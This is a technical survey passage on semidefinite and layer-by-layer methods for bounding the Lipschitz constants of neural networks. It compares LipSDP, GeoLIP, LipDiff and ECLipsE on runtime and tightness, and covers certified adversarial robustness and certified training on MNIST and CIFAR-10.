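Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per hidden unit, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of units. In 2022, Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample showing that LipSDP-Network does not always give an upper bound. It had been considered the tightest version, and its bounds had seemed remarkably accurate because they were almost equal to a simple lower bound on the true constant.

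The error is in the inequality for pairs, under which the difference between two units' output changes must lie between 0 and 1 times the difference between their input changes. Suppose the input to one ReLU unit rises from 0 to 1 while the input to another rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, so the difference between the output changes should be 0, but the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. A similar inequality holds for the two units' values at a single input, but not for changes between two inputs.

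The mistake also affected later work. Chordal-LipSDP speeds up the computation by exploiting zeros in the matrix, but Xu and Sivaranjani left it out of their comparison in *ECLipsE* because only one of its settings is valid.

LipSDP-Neuron uses only the inequalities for single units, so the derivation above proves it valid for networks of any depth. For two-layer networks, duality also shows that it has the same optimal approximation ratio as the ℓ2 program, √(π/2). Wang and colleagues took this as a hint that the tighter variant might be wrong. The hint is weak, since a valid method could be tighter on most networks without improving the worst case, but the counterexample proves that the variant is wrong.

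Nobody has proved an approximation ratio for deeper networks. The proofs for two layers rely on Grothendieck's inequality and its ℓ2 counterpart, which concern products of two signs, and the dual program's constraints for several layers do not reduce to that form. Wang and colleagues left open whether GeoLIP has any ratio that holds for all networks of a given kind, and conjectured that GeoLIP and LipSDP are hard to improve. The bound is still valid at every depth, but users cannot tell from theory how far it exceeds the true Lipschitz constant.

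Some evidence suggests that the semidefinite bounds are loose in the ℓ2 case. On small random networks, Xu and Sivaranjani got their tightest bounds from CPLip, a method by Combettes and Pesquet that does not use semidefinite programming. But the computation CPLip needs grows exponentially with the number of layers, and with 80 units per layer it could not finish within 15 minutes on networks with more than 20 layers.

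### How long the programs take

Wang and colleagues timed the programs on MNIST-trained networks, using the commercial solver MOSEK on a 48-processor workstation. The table gives their average times for two-layer networks, in seconds per class. LiPopt is an earlier ℓ∞ tool based on polynomial optimization, and LiPopt-2 is the version they could run.

| Hidden units | Natural relaxation, ℓ∞ | Dual program, ℓ∞ | LiPopt-2, ℓ∞ | Natural relaxation, ℓ2 | LipSDP, ℓ2 |
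|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1,533 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| 64 | 31.7 | 93.4 | 1,831 | 1.3 | 64.2 |
| 256 | 70.9 | 976.0 | 2,690 | 4.1 | 758.1 |

At 256 units the dual program took almost 14 times as long as the natural relaxation to reach the same ℓ∞ bound. Their matrices are the same size, and the modelling software's counts of variables and constraints are similar, so the difference in time probably comes from how the solver handles each form. In ℓ2 the natural relaxation also has a much smaller matrix. The dual program is therefore of little use for two-layer networks except as a check. The comparison with LiPopt is harder to interpret because LiPopt runs on a different solver.

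These times are for one class score. Bounding the differences between scores gives tighter certificates, but ten classes have 45 pairs to bound. If each pair takes as long as a single class, the 256-unit network would take about 53 minutes with the natural relaxation and 12 hours with the dual program.

Only the dual program in GeoLIP applies to deeper networks. With 64 units in each hidden layer, it took 120.9 seconds per class for three layers of weights, 284.3 for seven and 329.5 for eight. The eight-layer network took a third as long as the two-layer network with 256 units, although its matrix is larger. This may be because its narrow layers leave most of the matrix empty. LiPopt would need a higher-degree version for these networks, and its own projection for the degree-3 version was at least 200 hours on a two-layer network with 8 hidden units.

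Memory becomes a limit soon afterwards. General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods, which need few steps but must store and factor very large systems of equations. When Wang, Hu and colleagues ran LipSDP on a small convolutional MNIST network whose matrix had 4,021 rows, the solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB.

### LipDiff: an eigenvalue problem that can stop at any time

To get past this limit, Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote LipSDP for the kind of gradient descent that trains neural networks. Their tool, LipDiff, replaces the matrix condition with a penalty. If C is the matrix and λmax(C) its largest eigenvalue, LipDiff minimizes

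ζ + ρ · max(0, λmax(C)).

The penalty weight ρ must be large enough that violating the condition never improves the objective. To find a sufficient ρ, GeoLIP adds constraints that already hold. In a two-layer network, an ℓ2 perturbation of size at most 1 cannot change unit i by more than ‖wᵢ‖, so Δzᵢ² ≤ ‖wᵢ‖². These constraints leave the bound unchanged, but each adds a multiplier, and with these multipliers ρ = 2 + Σ‖wᵢ‖² is enough.

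The proof also shows why LipDiff can stop at any time. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of the current matrix is α > 0, so its multipliers don't yet give a valid bound. Raising γ and all the new multipliers by α, and ζ by ρα, subtracts α from every diagonal entry of C, which brings the largest eigenvalue to 0 and satisfies the condition. The resulting ζ is the value LipDiff minimizes, so half of it is a valid Lipschitz bound at every step, provided the eigenvalue is computed exactly.

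Wang, Hu and colleagues derived a formula for multipliers that reproduce the norm product, so the descent starts at the bound it is meant to improve. Each step takes little compute because the Lanczos algorithm, a standard way to approximate extreme eigenvalues, only has to multiply C by vectors.

On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, LipDiff reached a bound of 4.90 in 29 seconds, while LipSDP reached 4.82 in 55 seconds. The norm product was 9.31. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, whose matrix has 22,529 rows, LipDiff lowered the ℓ2 bound from 35.45 to 14.82 in 46 minutes on a GPU. When LipDiff started from random multipliers, the bound was still 1,732 after the same number of steps.

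The largest test was AlexNet, a 2012 network for the ImageNet photograph collection. Its matrix is too big even for LipDiff, so Wang, Hu and colleagues bounded parts of the network separately and multiplied the results. The bound fell from 67.77 to 22.41 for the three fully connected layers at the end, and from 2,886.73 to 2,354.77 for three of the convolutional layers. The combined bound is 73% below the norm product. But the matrix for the convolutional part has 140,609 rows, and they could only estimate its largest eigenvalue. Lanczos estimates tend to be too low, so the convolutional bound and the 73% reduction are not strictly certified. The reduction from the fully connected layers alone is 67%.

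Xu and Sivaranjani had much less success with LipDiff. It returned bounds 10 to 100 times the norm product on random networks of moderate size, and 10⁴ to 10⁶ times with 50 layers. This conflicts with the claim by Wang, Hu and colleagues that the result is never worse than the norm product. LipDiff starts at the norm product, but a descent step can overshoot, and ρ grows with the squared norm products of the layers, so in a deep network even a tiny positive eigenvalue can add a large penalty. Keeping the smallest value seen, including the first, would restore the guarantee.

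LipDiff handles only ℓ2. The repair step would also work for GeoLIP's ℓ∞ program on two-layer networks, with ρ = 1 + d + Σ‖wᵢ‖₁², but Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test this.

### Layer-by-layer methods

In LipSDP's large matrix condition, each layer's block is linked only to those of neighbouring layers. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani presented at NeurIPS in 2024, uses this structure to eliminate the layers one at a time, splitting the condition into an equivalent chain of conditions, each no larger than a single layer. It then fixes the multipliers in order by solving a small semidefinite program for each layer that accounts for the next weight matrix but no later ones. Because ECLipsE never revises earlier multipliers, the final set is valid but usually not optimal. For n hidden layers of m units, the computation falls from the order of n⁴m⁴ to nm⁴.

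A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, with a running time of order nm³. On random networks, ECLipsE's bounds were very close to LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's bounds were very close to those of the looser LipSDP-Layer. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 units per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000 units per layer.

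Later work has mostly tried to recover the tightness lost in the fast version. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive several other formulas for the multipliers and suggest computing every resulting bound and keeping the smallest. On four MNIST networks, the smallest bound was 3% to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast's. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute local bounds instead, using the range of inputs that can reach each unit to narrow its slope limits. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, use both LipDiff's formulation and the ECLipsE family to analyse control systems that contain a neural network. They describe the same trade-off: LipDiff's formulation keeps LipSDP's optimal value but needs more time and memory, while the closed formulas take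 very little computation but give looser bounds.

All of these layer-by-layer methods are for ℓ2. Among methods for ℓ∞, Xu and Sivaranjani list one that Shi and colleagues published in 2022, which scales well but computes local constants. Multiplying a global ℓ2 bound from ECLipsE or LipDiff by √d also gives an ℓ∞ bound. This bound cannot be tighter than GeoLIP's for the same network, because ECLipsE and LipDiff can at best match LipSDP, and the bound from GeoLIP's dual program is never larger than √d times LipSDP's. It is useful only where GeoLIP's program is too large to solve.

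## How tight the bounds are, and what they certify

GeoLIP's guarantee for two-layer networks describes the worst case, and deeper networks have no guarantee, so its tightness in practice has to be measured. Wang and colleagues trained eight fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST for ten epochs each, and all of them classified more than 92% of the test images correctly. Five have two layers of weights, with 8 to 256 hidden units. The other three have 3, 7 and 8 layers of weights, with 64 units in each hidden layer. For each network, they bounded the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of the output that scores the digit 8.

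The paper compares GeoLIP with two other upper bounds, the norm product and LiPopt-2. LiPopt, which Latorre, Rolland and Cevher published in 2020, writes the gradient norm as a polynomial p in the attacker's signs and the units' slopes. Each variable lies in a known interval, so its distances to the two ends, and products of such distances, are never negative. LiPopt uses a linear program to find the smallest λ for which λ − p is a sum of these products with non-negative coefficients. This λ is a valid bound. LiPopt-2 allows at most two factors per product, which is too few for the deeper networks.

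The table also lists the largest of the 200,000 sampled gradient norms and, for 8 and 16 hidden units, the exact FGL from exhaustive search.

| Network | Sampled | Exact FGL | GeoLIP | LiPopt-2 | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 8 units | 134.76 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 411.90 |
| 2 layers, 16 units | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 2 layers, 64 units | 253.89 | – | 287.60 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 |
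| 2 layers, 128 units | 266.22 | – | 346.27 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 |
| 2 layers, 256 units | 306.98 | – | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |
| 3 layers | 311.88 | – | 529.42 | – | 9,023.65 |
| 7 layers | 1,168.8 | – | 5,156.5 | – | 1.423 × 10⁷ |
| 8 layers | 1,130.6 | – | 8,327.2 | – | 8.237 × 10⁷ |

At 8 and 16 units, GeoLIP's bound is less than 6% above the exact FGL. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the sampled value and the FGL, which are equal in both networks, so it equals them too. Impossible activation patterns therefore add no error here, and all of the error comes from replacing signs with vectors.

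With 256 hidden units, the true constant is at least 306.98, so GeoLIP's bound exceeds it by at most 38%. The actual gap may be smaller, because the lower bound comes from random sampling, which may have missed the steepest inputs. LiPopt-2's bound grows looser relative to GeoLIP's as the hidden layer widens, from 1.27 times GeoLIP's bound at 8 units to 2.38 times at 256.

These results come from one network of each size and one score per network, but the bounds for different scores of the same network can differ a good deal. In the sample output in the *GeoLIP* repository, the bounds for the ten digits range from 285 to 407, and the bound for digit 8 is the second lowest, at 290.

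### The gap in deeper networks

At eight layers GeoLIP's bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the norm product, but it is also 7.4 times the sampled value. At three layers it is only 1.7 times the sampled value. This ratio is a product of three factors, each at least 1:

(GeoLIP bound / FGL) × (FGL / true constant) × (true constant / sampled value).

The experiment gives only the product. Isolating the first factor would require the exact FGL, but the eight-layer network's 448 hidden units have about 10¹³⁵ possible activation patterns, too many to enumerate.

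The second factor could be large. Kuang and colleagues argue that semidefinite bounds can become exponentially loose with depth, because the error from ignoring the biases can multiply from layer to layer. The third factor could also be large, since random inputs may all miss the steep regions. The sampled value is slightly lower at eight layers than at seven, although GeoLIP's bound is 61% higher. The lower sampled value could reflect a real difference between the two networks or a failure of the sampling.

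In all three deeper networks, the total gap works out to about 1.3× per hidden layer. An error that compounds with depth would produce this pattern, but any of the three factors could compound this way.

### How much a converted LipSDP bound loses

GeoLIP and LipSDP give the same ℓ2 bounds on the two-layer networks, and these bounds are very tight. At 8 units, the bound is 6.531 and the exact FGL is 6.527. At 256 units, the bound is 18.590, the sampled value is 14.610, and the norm product is 35.716.

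Multiplied by √784 = 28, the ℓ2 bounds can be compared with GeoLIP's ℓ∞ bounds:

| Hidden units | ℓ2 bound | ℓ2 bound × 28 | GeoLIP, ℓ∞ | Excess over GeoLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.531 | 182.9 | 142.19 | 29% |
| 16 | 8.801 | 246.4 | 185.18 | 33% |
| 64 | 12.573 | 352.0 | 287.60 | 22% |
| 128 | 15.205 | 425.7 | 346.27 | 23% |
| 256 | 18.590 | 520.5 | 425.04 | 22% |

The comparison assumes that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures are for the same networks and the same class score. The networks are probably the same, because the repository's script saves each trained network and reloads it for later runs, including those with the ℓ2 option.

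If so, Wang and colleagues overstate the problem for these networks when they say such conversions are too loose to be useful. The converted bound is tighter than LiPopt-2's from 16 units upward, and about half as large at 256 units. Even the ℓ2 norm product, multiplied by 28, is 1,000 at 256 units, just below LiPopt-2's 1,012.

The loss from conversion depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. If all 784 partial derivatives have the same size, nothing is lost. If they follow a normal distribution, the converted bound is too large by a factor of √(π/2), about 1.25, which is close to what the table shows. If the gradient is concentrated on one pixel, the factor is the full 28. The converted bound could therefore be much looser for a network that relies on a few pixels. There are no published ℓ2 figures for the three deeper networks.

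### From a bound to a certificate

Wang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a tool proves that the correct prediction holds throughout a given radius. Their bounds do allow a rough calculation of the certified radius for a single image. Suppose two class scores of the 256-unit network each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 425, and the margin between them at some image is 8.5. Their difference then has a constant of at most 850, so the certified ℓ∞ radius against that rival class is 8.5/850 = 0.01.

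This radius is in the network's input units, and the repository's documentation does not specify how the inputs are scaled. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then 0.01 is about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. MNIST code often also divides pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.31. In that case 0.01 is 0.8 of a grey level, which is smaller than any possible change to an 8-bit image, so the certificate covers none.

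Current work on MNIST uses radii of 0.1 and 0.3, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). With these constants, a radius of 0.1 requires a margin of 85. If scores are read as log-odds, as is usual, a margin of 8.5 means odds of about 5,000 to 1 for the predicted class, and a margin of 85 means about 10³⁷ to 1.

A tighter global bound would not help much. We know from the sampled gradients that the constant for the digit 8 is at least 307. If both scores had a constant of 307, adding the two constants would still give a radius of only 0.014.

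Running the program on the score difference is better than adding the two scores' constants. Adding them assumes that a single perturbation can lower one score and raise the other, both at their maximum rates. Often it can't, because the two scores share their hidden units. A unit with the same output weight for both classes moves both scores equally and has no effect on the margin. In the extreme case where one score is always the other minus 8.5, the difference never changes, but the sum of the constants is still 850.

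Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. The same is true of GeoLIP's bounds for two-layer networks, because the program's objective is linear in the output weights for fixed unit vectors. Its maximum for a difference of two scores therefore cannot exceed the sum of the maxima for the two scores. As a rough guide, if the output weights of the two classes were unrelated and similar in size, the weights of the difference would be about √2 times as large as those of either score. The bound would then be near 600 instead of 850, and the radius would grow to 0.014.

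### Training a network to fit its certificate

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues applied their equivalent program to score differences in MNIST networks with 500 hidden units. The bound was tighter than the ℓ2 norm product bound on every network, but it was still too high to give meaningful certificates for networks trained in ordinary ways. The same must hold for GeoLIP, because its program has the same value.

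They then made the bound part of training. For every pair of classes, they added a penalty to the loss that pushes the bound down. Solving a semidefinite program at each training step would be far too slow, so they used an upper bound on its value. Let M be the program's weight matrix, with D rows, and let P be any matrix the program allows. Then for any numbers c₁, …, c_D,

⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · max(0, λmax(M − diag(c))) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0),

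where ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. To see this, split M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The first part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue, if positive, times the trace of P, which is at most D. The second contributes at most the sum of the positive cᵢ, since no diagonal entry of P exceeds 1. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the numbers c along with the weights, and every step comes with a valid bound. LipDiff later used a similar eigenvalue penalty.

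The resulting network misclassified 4.2% of clean test images. At ε = 0.1, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps raised the error to about 16%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 35%.

However, the certificate worked only on a network trained for it. Raghunathan and colleagues compared it with Kolter and Wong's linear-programming certificate on networks of the same architecture. On the network trained against the semidefinite bound, the linear-programming bound guaranteed only that the error was at most 99%. On the network trained against the linear-programming bound, that bound limited the error to 26%, while the semidefinite bound limited it only to 93%. The attack caused only 15% and 22% error on the two networks, respectively, so both were far more robust than the mismatched certificates showed. Kolter and Wong's method also extends to deeper networks.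 Their convolutional classifier in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) has a proven error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

Training against the norm product takes less computation, and it has worked well for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues discuss the example of GloRo, a training method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021, and suggest that the looseness of the product explains the difference. At 256 units, the product is 2.4 times the sampled constant for ℓ2 and 8.8 times for ℓ∞. A loose bound makes training suppress the weights more than robustness requires, which lowers accuracy.

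The geometry gives a plausible reason why the product bound is looser for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ product is computed as if every hidden unit were as sensitive as the most sensitive one, and as if each received the pixel changes that move it most, but no single perturbation does that for all of them. The ℓ2 operator norm measures how far one shared direction can move all the units together.

In ℓ2, the norm product can compete with semidefinite methods during training. Kuang and colleagues combined it with an activation function made of sines and cosines. For most of the Lipschitz limits they tested, their classifiers reached a lower loss than networks built from semidefinite conditions.

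Training under LipSDP's condition is harder, because the condition is not jointly convex in the weights and multipliers. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) change variables to make it convex, but the computation for each semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of hidden units. For larger networks, they split the condition into one per layer. By their theorem, the best value for each layer is then the square of its ℓ2 operator norm, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives the norm product again.

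### Local bounds

A local bound can certify a larger radius at a single image than a global bound can, because it doesn't have to cover distant inputs that look like pure noise. If L(r) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the score difference within distance r of the image, and m is the margin, the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/L(r). Increasing r can also raise L(r), which lowers m/L(r), so the best choice of r is near the point where r equals m/L(r). Finding it may require computing several bounds per image.

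If the margin is again 8.5 and the local constant within distance 0.1 is 80 (an invented figure), then m/L(r) is 0.106. This exceeds 0.1, so the certificate covers the full 0.1, ten times the radius obtained from the two global constants.

Xu and Sivaranjani found that the ℓ2 bound from ECLipsE-Gen-Local approaches the exact gradient norm at the region's centre as the region shrinks. Even the tightest global method cannot do this. Shi and colleagues provide the corresponding local method for ℓ∞.

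Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, bound the worst score difference around an image directly, without using the Lipschitz constant. Their new semidefinite program works for ReLU networks of any depth. It gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it, which their first program could not do.

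### Certified training for ℓ∞ in 2026

Wang and colleagues hoped that their programs could be used to train smooth networks, but the leading ℓ∞ methods for ReLU networks instead rely on interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and a highest value for every unit, layer by layer. These intervals are looser than the alternatives, yet training with them has worked better, apparently because the resulting loss is smoother and easier to optimize. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) combines interval bounds with adversarial examples during training, and also trains the network to imitate the internal features of a teacher network trained only on adversarial examples. A much more precise verifier then checks each test image for up to ten minutes, splitting undecided ReLU units into "on" and "off" cases.

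On CIFAR-10, this gives 64.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, with 81.6% accuracy on clean images. At 8/255, certified accuracy is 35.1% and clean accuracy is 55.2%. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, certified accuracy at 1/255 is 14.1%.

The teacher network shows again how much certification depends on training. At 2/255 it resisted a standard set of attacks on 73.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, more than the certified network. But the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images De Palma tested, compared with 64.4% for the certified network.

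At 8/255, networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit do better than ReLU networks. The best of them is SortNet, whose units sort their inputs. Sorting never increases an ℓ∞ distance. SortNet's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction, so bounding it doesn't require a program like GeoLIP's.

More training data also helps networks of this kind. Brau and colleagues report that artificially generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is still far below accuracy under known attacks. The CIFAR-10 record under known attacks is an uncertified 74% at 8/255, from a network trained on 300 million generated images.
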